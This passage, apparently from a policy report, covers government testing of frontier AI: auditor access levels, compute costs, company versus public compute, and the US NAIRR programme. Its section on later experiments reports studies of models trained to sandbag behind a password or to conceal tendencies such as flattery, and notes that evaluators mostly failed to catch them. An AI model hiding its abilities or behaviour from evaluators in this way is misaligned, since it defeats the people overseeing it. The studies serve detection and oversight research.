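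The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they concern different kinds of audit. Cen and Alur's main case is a New York City law on bias in hiring software. Audits under that law measure rates, such as how often the software selects men and women, and sampling works well for this. If a tester tries 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate for prompts of that kind is below about 0.1%. But someone trying to build a weapon does not choose prompts at random, and needs only one that works. Casper and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for tests of dangerous abilities.

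### What later experiments found

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators could catch a model sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding what it can do. A red team prepared five models, two of which it trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained any of the models.

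The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked genuine. Probes picked up signs of deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them.

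The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, but it still classified only two of the five correctly. However, training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it worked poorly for detection. A government that mainly wants to measure a model's abilities may not need to know whether the model was hiding them. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that hides its abilities to pursue its own goals could be harder to unlock than one with a password.

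*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden behaviour instead of hidden ability, and found results more favourable to black-box methods. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 unwelcome tendencies, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model using ordinary conversation and, in most set-ups, one extra tool. The agent then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

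The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58% with the best tool, which was black-box. In that tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but they helped little or made results worse on others. One of them, which altered the target's activations to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

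A model's internals may contain more useful evidence than these results suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often neglected its tools, mistook noise for evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might have made better use of the white-box tools. The best black-box tool also needed more than public access, since an ordinary chat product does not let users remove the chat format.

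*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps explain when black-box methods work. In its experiments, an auditing agent tried to find biases that researchers had planted in models. The agent's success with black-box tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model put its bias into words. The paper also argues that researchers should test white-box tools in combination with black-box ones, because anyone who can read a model's activations can almost certainly talk to it too. The value of white-box access to a government therefore depends on how much it adds to what the government can already learn by questioning the model.

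So far, fine-tuning has the best record. Che and colleagues used it to recover hidden knowledge, and Taylor and colleagues used it to recover hidden ability, while probes and similar tools gave mixed results. If a government could negotiate only one more kind of access beyond a helpful-only interface, unrestricted fine-tuning would probably be the most useful. White-box tools may become more valuable if they improve, or if models become better at hiding things from testers who can only question them.

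### When a government needs its own machines

Most of this access does not require the government to run the model.

| Access | Whose chips run the model | What the government supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Developer's or its cloud supplier's | Sandboxes for agents, payment for tokens |
| Safeguards removed, with reasoning and probabilities visible | Developer's or its cloud supplier's | Sandboxes, and payment if the developer charges |
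| Fine-tuning service | Developer's or its cloud supplier's | Training examples |
| Activations and gradients through a controlled interface | Developer's or its cloud supplier's | Code for the analysis |
| Copy of the weights | Government's, rented or owned | Chips, software and security |
| Documents about training | None | Expert readers and secure storage |

A government may want its own machines, rented or owned, to host an open-weight model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If it can get a copy of a developer's model, it can also use them to ask questions that it cannot show to the developer. AISI notes that working out in detail how AI could contribute to serious harm often requires highly sensitive information about specific methods and the people who might use them. A government may also want its own machines for research that no developer's interface supports, such as trying a new way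 of altering activations.

The minimum number of chips depends on the size of the model. Suppose a developer publishes one with a trillion parameters (individual weights) and stores each in one byte. The weights take up a trillion bytes, or 1,000 gigabytes. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, the government needs

1,000 / 192 ≈ 5.2

or at least six chips, before allowing for any working memory. Six chips hold 1,152 gigabytes, which leaves 152 for everything else. The model also has to store intermediate results for the text it is working on, and these grow with the length of the text and the number of test attempts running at once. A server with eight such chips would leave 536 gigabytes free, which is much more practical for agents with long records.

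The same model would need at least 11 chips at two bytes per parameter, but would fit on three at half a byte. Heavy compression can change a model's answers, however, and the government would be testing something slightly different from what other people use.

Retraining the model from scratch takes far more memory. Common training methods use around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips must also store gradients and the running averages that guide each adjustment. That comes to 16,000 gigabytes, or at least 84 chips, again not counting working memory.

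The difference in computation is even greater. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. The 800-run hacking test described earlier would use at most 40 billion tokens. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, repeating the training would take over 1,100 times as many operations as that test.

Many very large open-weight models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory. If a model used one in 30 of its parameters and each chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second, six chips would take about 13 days to run the test. The same six would take 40 years to train the model, even if training could fit in their memory. Real speeds vary widely, but a government with ample chips to test a model may have far too few to reproduce it.

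Fine-tuning takes much less compute than retraining. One common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to plant the hidden behaviours in their 56 models. The chips need to store gradients and running averages only for the added weights, so the memory required can be much closer to what is needed to run the model. A few servers may therefore be enough for most of the training in a test.

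### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about theft of the weights. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without its safeguards, and the developer cannot get that copy back. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues cite the case as an example of accidental exposure. If governments held copies of closed models, thieves would have more places to steal them from.

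Shallower access also carries risks. Researchers have recovered part of a commercial model by querying it, and Charnock and colleagues warn that output probabilities can reveal details such as a model's size. A competitor can also train its own model on another model's answers, a practice known as distillation that requires only the ability to send queries. A criminal who stole a password to a helpful-only model would have a powerful system with no safeguards. Hurel and colleagues conclude that risk rises gradually with access, and that even apparently low-risk access can help an attacker towards something worse.

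Trade secrets are another concern. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial AI product. A developer may therefore be especially reluctant to share training documents, even though examining them takes almost no compute. An evaluator who works with several companies might also carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues respond that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk, since AI developers regularly recruit from each other.

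Outside testing also takes staff time. The developer's staff have to set up accounts, answer technical questions and supervise the work, often just before a release. A longer test may delay the release, or the developer may keep changing the model during the test, so the tested version differs from the one customers get. Charnock and colleagues suggest that shared standards would reduce the time spent negotiating, and that each company could appoint one person to coordinate the test.

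Casper and colleagues propose protecting the weights by keeping them on the developer's servers. In what they call "de facto white-box" access, the tester sends in code that analyses or alters the model and gets back the results, but cannot copy the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the same category and describes sandboxes and encrypted interfaces as possible ways to provide it. The tester could develop the code on a mock model before submitting it to run on the real one. The difficulty is deciding which results are safe to return, because some combinations of internal numbers would let a tester reconstruct the weights.

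A secure room at the developer's site allows more freedom, because testers could work directly with the model on machines that never leave the building, under confidentiality agreements like those that employees sign. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues add precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts that shut down automatically and logs of everything a visitor does. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it.

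On-site work protects the developer's secrets better than the government's. A company that logs its visitors' activity could learn which weapons questions a state considers important. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that even its owner cannot easily inspect, might eventually keep both the model's weights and the government's questions private. Charnock and colleagues judge that such tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

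Even with full access, the government has to trust that the model it tests is the one the developer will release. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. It considers the top two levels unachievable with current technology and organisation.

Outside evaluators get much less access in practice than has been proposed. The AI Security Institute has received non-public tools and details of safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. They thought companies could already offer fine-tuning and output probabilities without serious security risks. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and in Britain a company can still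 refuse access altogether. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic did so with its latest model in September 2026.

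## How far ahead of governments are companies in compute, and does it matter for testing?

Companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and their lead over governments and universities has grown quickly since 2019. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) traced this change in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by compiling a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that came into use between 2019 and early 2025.

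### A list of AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues could not rely on the Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers. Owners enter it voluntarily, and cloud companies have little reason to tie up an expensive machine for the qualifying test. The test also uses much more precise arithmetic than AI does. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar scores on it, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

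Instead, they ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "GPU cluster", covering 12 days at a time. A language model picked out the names and chip counts of possible systems, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They included a system if it stood on a single campus, had chips suited to training AI, and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer of its day. To estimate performance, they multiplied the number of chips by the top speed the maker advertised.

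In 2019, companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the dataset, and governments and universities owned about 60%. By 2025, companies owned about 80% and the public sector about 15%, with the rest in mixed ownership.

In 2019 the largest machine was Summit, a scientific supercomputer at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It cost about $200 million. In March 2025 the largest was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and had 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, cost about $600 million and had 22% of Colossus's performance.

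The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold. The ratio between them therefore grew by

2.7 / 1.9 ≈ 1.42

times a year. At that rate it doubles in

ln 2 / ln 1.42 ≈ 2.0 years.

Colossus was about 4.5 times as powerful as El Capitan in March 2025, so the same trend would put the leading company machine about nine times ahead by March 2027. But the growth rates are uncertain. Pilz and colleagues give 90% ranges of 2.5 to 2.9 times a year for companies and 1.6 to 2.2 for the public sector. At the extremes of those ranges, the companies' lead would double in as little as 14 months or as much as five and a half years. Governments also build few such machines, so one large new system could narrow the gap for a while.

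### What the dataset leaves out

The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments are usually more open about their machines than companies are, so the true company share is probably higher than 80%.

The public share is also a poor measure of how much compute is available for testing AI. Summit and similar machines serve many branches of science, and a government's AI testers may get little or no time on them.

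OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of a newer site, Colossus 2, from xAI. The deal costs up to $15 billion a year.

A government can also rent chips. Pilz and colleagues point out that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can be too expensive for academics, but a national testing body could afford more. Renting 3,000 chips for 30 days would cost between $3.2 million and $6.5 million at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Prices may not stay that low, since Epoch AI found that they rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

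### The gap in late 2026

Epoch AI has since published newer estimates, which show how the trend has developed. They are not an independent check on the older ones, because Epoch staff helped to build the Pilz dataset.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

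Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer uses, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that many companies have used to train AI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, roughly 17 times as many as two years before. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, though these estimates have wide ranges. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s by the performance figures in the Pilz dataset. OpenAI was therefore using roughly 40 times as much compute as El Capitan provides, a much wider gap than the one between single machines.

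Single sites have also grown quickly, with the record for computing capacity at one site doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, and Colossus 2 second, with 946. These estimates are rough enough that the true order could be the reverse, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

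Company spending explains most of this growth. Goldman (2026), in *Fortune*, put the capital spending of the four largest cloud and data-centre companies at just over $200 billion in 2024 and close to $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. Much of this money pays for things other than frontier models, such as the systems that choose advertisements, but the developers themselves also spend heavily. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, well over 100 times what Britain paid for Isambard-AI.

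Some governments are investing heavily in "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for computing projects that countries other than the US support in their national interest. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI found that companies seem to own most of them, so public money spent on these projects may not give government testers any computing time.

The capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it rose 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity rose 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity covers arithmetic as well as memory and the links between chips, which agents depend on heavily because they keep rereading long records of their work. This growth could help testers who rent new chips or pay by the token, but a government that bought a supercomputer two years ago still has older chips.

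### Testing needs very little of this compute

A government does not have to match a company's compute to test its models, because a test takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released. The 800-run hacking test described earlier would cost less than $48,000, which is under one ten-thousandth of the cost of those training runs. A government could pay for more than 1,000 such tests with a thousandth of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026.

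The gap could still affect testing indirectly, through the supply of compute. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. It expects a shortage to raise the price of access to the most capable models. Testers would then compete with paying customers for compute, often in the busy weeks before a release.

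A shortage of compute may also leave testing bodies short of labour. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices customers pay. If developers use agents to write experiments and read results, a testing body that can afford only a few agents may fall behind, even if each test costs little. Nobody has measured this effect on public evaluators, but it could become the most important way the compute gap affects testing.

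Pilz and colleagues raise a different concern, that governments may lose track of what companies can do. Companies publish less about their research than universities do, and they now run most of the leading AI supercomputers. More publicly owned chips would do little to fix this. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could instead require companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure.

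### The studies that the gap rules out

Research that involves training models costs much more than testing them. The table gives rough costs for compute alone, assuming $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour where the estimate is based on rented chips.

| Work | Approximate compute cost |
|---|---|
| 800-run hacking test of a finished model | Under $48,000 |
| 15 training runs of a model with 7 billion parameters | $140,000 to $280,000 |
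| One year of final training runs at the Chinese company Z.ai, 2024–25 | $27 million |
| Repeating the training of xAI's Grok 4 once | $520 million to $1 billion |
| OpenAI's research and development compute, 2024 | $5 billion |

Grok 4's training is the largest publicly known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Pilz and colleagues assume that large training runs achieve about 40% of that. Repeating the run would take

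5 × 10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds,

or about 350 million chip-hours. Colossus could do this in about 10 weeks. El Capitan would need about 11 months, during which it could do nothing else. The real figure could be much higher, because chips run less efficiently in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

A government that wanted to reproduce a frontier model would also need to know how to train it. Final training runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and much of the rest went to trying out ideas and producing training data. Without the developer's training methods, the government would have to repeat some of that work.

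Few governments would want to train a copy of a model just to check it, since testing the original costs far less. The compute gap matters more for research into how dangerous traits arise. To find out whether a kind of training text makes a model deceptive, researchers have to train at least two models that differ only in that text. They usually need more, because results vary by chance from run to run. Comparing five mixtures of text with three runs of each would take 15 runs.

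A university could do this at a modest scale. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) measured how long training takes on the kind of hardware academics have, and estimated that a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take 32 days on eight H100s. All 15 runs could therefore finish in about a month on 120 H100s. Even one pair of runs at the scale of Grok 4 would cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

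Researchers can partly get around this by training a series of smaller models and checking whether the result changes with size, as AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute did in their study of malicious training documents. Their result was stable across sizes, which makes it more likely to hold for larger models. But small models cannot show a trait that appears only at a larger scale. Only someone with a frontier developer's resources could check directly whether Geodesic Research's results on text about well-behaved AI hold for a model like Grok 4.

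Safety methods raise the same problem when developers apply them from the start of training. Methods applied later take less compute to check, because researchers can start from a trained model and apply the method to one copy but not another. Even for an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, updating every weight would take at least 84 large chips, which a well-equipped university might have. For a closed model, researchers would need more than chips. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists what outsiders would need to check one common type of published claim, including the training settings, the model before its safety training, and the reward model, which scores answers during training. Developers almost never release the reward model or the evaluation software.

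### What academics can run

Academic researchers would do much of this work, and most of them have very little compute. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical researcher could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. About 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several servers, which makes it hard to train models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

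The survey was small, and the researchers recruited people through social media and word of mouth. But published papers suggest something similar. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined the hardware reported in papers from leading conferences on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs, only 11.7% used nine or more. The median computing power that year was 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to four of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips from 2020. The median had grown about 14-fold in five years, or roughly 1.7-fold a year, more slowly than the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers. About half of the papers did not report both the type and number of GPUs, so the true median could be different.

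Universities also have shared clusters. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, put a typical campus system at a few hundred data-centre GPUs. The 15-run experiment would fit on such a system, but it would take up a large share of it for a month while other researchers waited. Some survey respondents were already waiting two or three days for a few GPUs.

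Four GPUs are enough for a good deal of safety research. Between 70% and 80% of those surveyed used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, and 57% used them to analyse how models work. About 17% reported experiments with pre-training (the initial training on a large body of data) for models with fewer than a billion parameters. Open weights make much of this work possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that they let people with few resources study and build on models far too expensive for them to train. In October 2026, the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was about six or seven months behind the best closed ones, so researchers using it could study hacking abilities that were at the frontier that spring.

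Without enough compute for controlled training experiments, researchers can believe a mistaken explanation for years. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text. Researchers at first credited much of its success to the way its training scored matches between images and captions. About three years later, more controlled experiments showed that they had given the scoring method too much credit. A similar mistake about why a model behaves safely could lead developers and governments to rely on a method that does not work.

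Money is less of an obstacle for governments than for universities. According to Denain and Wu, Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute over a year in 2024 and 2025, and MiniMax, another Chinese company, spent $141 million. A large state could pay for a public research programme on that scale, though it would be well short of the frontier and costs have risen since. Both companies may have saved money by learning from the leading companies' work. But with even a tenth of Z.ai's budget, researchers could repeat the 15-run experiment at least 75 times, or try it on considerably larger models.

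## What does US public research compute offer to those who study frontier models?

American researchers who need more computing power than their institution has can apply for public compute. The main scheme for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research, leads it. NAIRR mostly gives researchers time on computers that universities and government laboratories already run, along with cloud credits, models and data that companies donate.

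### From pilot to permanent programme

In 2020 Congress told NSF and the White House science office to form a task force to plan the resource. The task force worked from June 2021 until April 2023. That October, President Biden ordered NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days, and NSF did so in January 2024. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* lists 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations as partners at the launch.

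The pilot initially prioritized research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, along with uses of AI in health care and the environment. NAIRR's aims are now broader. NSF lists four: faster discovery, a larger AI workforce, wider use of AI resources, and better "interpretability, security and trust". By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects.

NSF is now turning the pilot into a lasting service. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF is paying $35 million for this over five years, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. The centre will run the national application portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply resources. The award covers operations and coordination but not research or the purchase of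 infrastructure, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of NSF's call for bids, so the money will not buy chips.

### How a researcher gets an award

Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, usually a university or non-profit. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as it stood in January 2026. Applicants submit a proposal of under three pages, with a calculation of the resources the project needs. At least two reviewers assess it. A committee with a representative from every resource provider then matches successful proposals to machines or credits, and may award less than requested. Applicants get a decision within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Successful applicants must use the award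 within 12 months and make their results openly available.

Dahan and colleagues cite benchmarking existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of suitable work. But the timetable is too slow for testing a model around its release, when the AI Security Institute's standard tests take one to two weeks. Reviewers decide on smaller start-up awards faster, within two weeks. These awards give a researcher up to three months on one resource, which could be enough for a first look at a new open-weight model.

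The duty to publish helps other researchers check the work, but it poorly suits findings too dangerous to release. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department lead a secure branch of NAIRR meant to protect sensitive data, such as medical records. NSF's description of the branch does not mention hazardous tests of AI models.

Winning an award does not guarantee that a researcher can use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten schemes that offer AI access to academics, including NAIRR. Nine stated who could apply, but seven reported no measure of whether people used what they received. Lavinda had won a 25-seat AI workspace from a company and asked the university's IT department to approve it, as university policy required. Eighteen days later, the department had not given a substantive reply. That case did not involve NAIRR and cannot show how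 common such delays are, but it is a reason to read NSF's totals as counts of awards, not completed studies.

### What an award can pay for

According to Dahan and colleagues' slides, the federally funded machines open to NAIRR applicants had 1,360 H100-generation chips in January 2026. They also had about 900 older A100s, which are roughly a third as fast. NAIRR projects get only part of this capacity because other scientists use the same machines. Even if NAIRR had all 1,360 newer chips for a year, it would have just under 12 million chip-hours. At that rate, repeating the training of Grok 4, which used about 350 million chip-hours, would take about 29 years.

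The pilot began with more compute. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the machines available in April 2024 were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, but 87.5% of that came from the Energy Department's Summit, which was due to close that October. The rest was equivalent to only about 600 H100s.

CSET also added up the computing time that the pilot had allocated to AI projects by the summer of 2024, and got about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* gives an early count of more than 150 awards. Dividing the total by 150 gives

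3.2 × 10²⁴ / 150 ≈ 2.1 × 10²² operations

per award, or about 7,900 hours on one H100. This is a rough figure, because the two counts may not cover the same projects. A few very large awards probably also raise the average, so the typical award may be much smaller.

The table compares that average with the cost of several kinds of study. The first row uses the earlier example of a trillion-parameter open-weight model.

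| Work | Approximate H100-hours | Compared with an average award |
|---|---|---|
| 800-run hacking test of the open-weight model | 1,900 | A quarter |
| One training run of a model with 7 billion parameters | 6,100 | Three-quarters |
| 15 such training runs | 92,000 | 12 times |
| Repeating the training of Grok 4 | 350 million | 44,000 times |

An average award could therefore be enough for about four large tests of an open-weight model. The model needs at least 13 H100s if each has 80 gigabytes of memory, and one test on 16 would take about five days. The same award would be enough for one small training run, but not for the 15-run experiment.

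Some teams get far more compute than average. NVIDIA describes a project on chemistry models that received a 40-GPU cluster through NAIRR and used another 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. If the 40 GPUs were H100s, they could complete the 15 training runs in 96 days. A safety study of this size is therefore possible through NAIRR but would need one of the larger awards.

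Applicants have asked for more than the pilot could supply. When NSF announced the first 35 projects in May 2024, its director said that 50 had received positive reviews but there were not yet the resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that NSF had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. Some of the other requests may have been weak or still under review, so the difference does not measure the shortage exactly.

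### How much goes to safety research

NSF does not appear to publish the share of NAIRR that goes to safety, testing or interpretability (the study of how models work inside). NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* and Antypas's slides together highlight eight projects, and four of them concern the security, robustness or inner workings of AI models. The others include work on identifying farm pests, planning cancer treatment and tracking wildfires. Agencies choose examples to show a programme's range and appeal, so the true share is probably well below half.

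An estimate based on the donations is much lower. Seven of the pledges on NSF's list have a dollar value, and they add up to about $57 million. The only one specifically for safety work is OpenAI's pledge of up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. That is under 2% of the total, though researchers can also use the general donations for safety. The true share of NAIRR's resources is probably between these two figures. Classifying the projects on NSF's published list of awards could give a better estimate.

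Among the highlighted projects, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University may be the most useful to people who study frontier models. It uses DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, and will let researchers across the country examine the internal computations of large language models. Antypas says the aim is to let scientists "probe and alter" the internals of models with a trillion parameters. A typical academic with four GPUs could not load a model of that size. A shared copy would give many such researchers white-box access if the model's developer has released the weights.

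### Dependence on company donations

Companies supply much of what NAIRR offers. According to Antypas's March 2025 figures, government agencies supported 266 projects and industry supported 172, with some projects counted under both. NVIDIA pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Antypas concluded from the first year that the partnership gave researchers a much richer set of resources than public machines alone could have.

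But companies can withdraw what they donate. By January 2026, Dahan and colleagues had listed the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause". They give no reason for the pause, and the companies may have delivered everything they had promised. Researchers could no longer apply for the largest donation of compute on NSF's list.

Donors also influence which questions researchers can study. Anthropic's pledge gave ten researchers access to its Claude model for projects related to climate change. OpenAI's $1 million for safety and related research would pay for 20 to 125 hacking tests of 800 runs each, depending on how many runs reached their token limit. That is a useful amount for academics, but credits normally buy the same product that customers get, and NSF does not mention a version with the safeguards removed in its description of the pledge.

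The matching committee includes every resource provider, so a company that donates resources could learn of a plan to test its model before the work starts. Applicants who request only government-funded resources can ask NSF to hide their proposals from the outside partners. This protects a study of an open-weight model on public machines, but not one that needs the company's own credits.

### The CREATE AI Act

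NAIRR grew out of a presidential order and has no law of its own, but the CREATE AI Act would give it one. Senators introduced a version, S. 4441, on 29 April 2026, and AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved its version, H.R. 2385, by 29 to 0 on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

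The Senate bill would require NSF to set up the permanent resource within a year of the bill becoming law. According to CongressDocket's summary, researchers, teachers and students at American universities and non-profits could use it, as could federal bodies and some small businesses. Staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre could presumably apply too, although the summary mentions no capacity set aside for testing.

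Neither bill seems to provide money for NAIRR. CongressDocket's summary gives no sum and describes a resource that depends on contributions from federal agencies, states and outside organisations. Roll Call's report on the House committee covers a dispute over funding for the testing centre but gives no figure for NAIRR. Even if a final bill named a sum, it would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations act.

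The bills also have little time left. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House went home in September until after the November midterm elections. If Congress does not pass the act before its term ends in early January 2027, both versions will lapse. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a larger AI bill that includes NAIRR. That bill would override many state AI laws, so NAIRR could become part of a much more contentious argument.

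NSF's budget may matter more than either version. The White House requested $3.96 billion in discretionary funding for NSF for fiscal year 2027, including $655 million for AI, according to the agency's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The total is less than half of the $8.75 billion that Congress approved for 2026. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* notes that the White House asked for a similar cut for 2026 and Congress refused it. Even so, a long funding dispute would make it hard for NSF to promise researchers several years of compute.

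### Other public machines

NSF also runs ACCESS, an older programme that gives researchers in all fields time on many of the same supercomputers. It has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current award ends in 2027, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). In August 2026 NSF announced a further $100 million for state and regional AI hubs. If NSF spent all of it renting chips at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, it would get 33 million to 67 million chip-hours, but some of the money will go to training people and to data.

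The Energy Department has much larger machines, including El Capitan. It supported some of the NAIRR pilot's first 35 projects, and its *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists AI safety among their subjects. Access to government computing centres often depends on a researcher's field or source of funding, and can also depend on the project's size. NAIRR applicants who wanted to use Summit needed a project that required at least 20% of the machine, which ruled out most tests of finished models.

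The department's capacity may soon grow. The White House proposed $1.2 billion in its 2027 budget for seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to the newsletter *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST*. That is 34 times the five-year award for the NAIRR centre. The newsletter mentions no share for evaluating AI models. Without a set share, testers would have to compete with physicists, chemists and climate scientists for computing time.

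New York and California have their own schemes. Empire AI, which began in New York in 2024, is a group of universities and research institutions that share a computing centre in Buffalo. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute and report by January 2027. Both schemes are meant for public-interest research in general, not specifically for evaluation.

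### Whether NAIRR helps with oversight

Supporters of NAIRR argue that it brings more people into AI research. Obernolte told the House committee that as computing costs rise, advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Klosowski (2026) adds in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* that universities and hospitals know which questions matter in their own work. They can test whether a model performs well outside the setting where its developer built it. A government testing body that concentrates on weapons and hacking is unlikely to do much of this testing.

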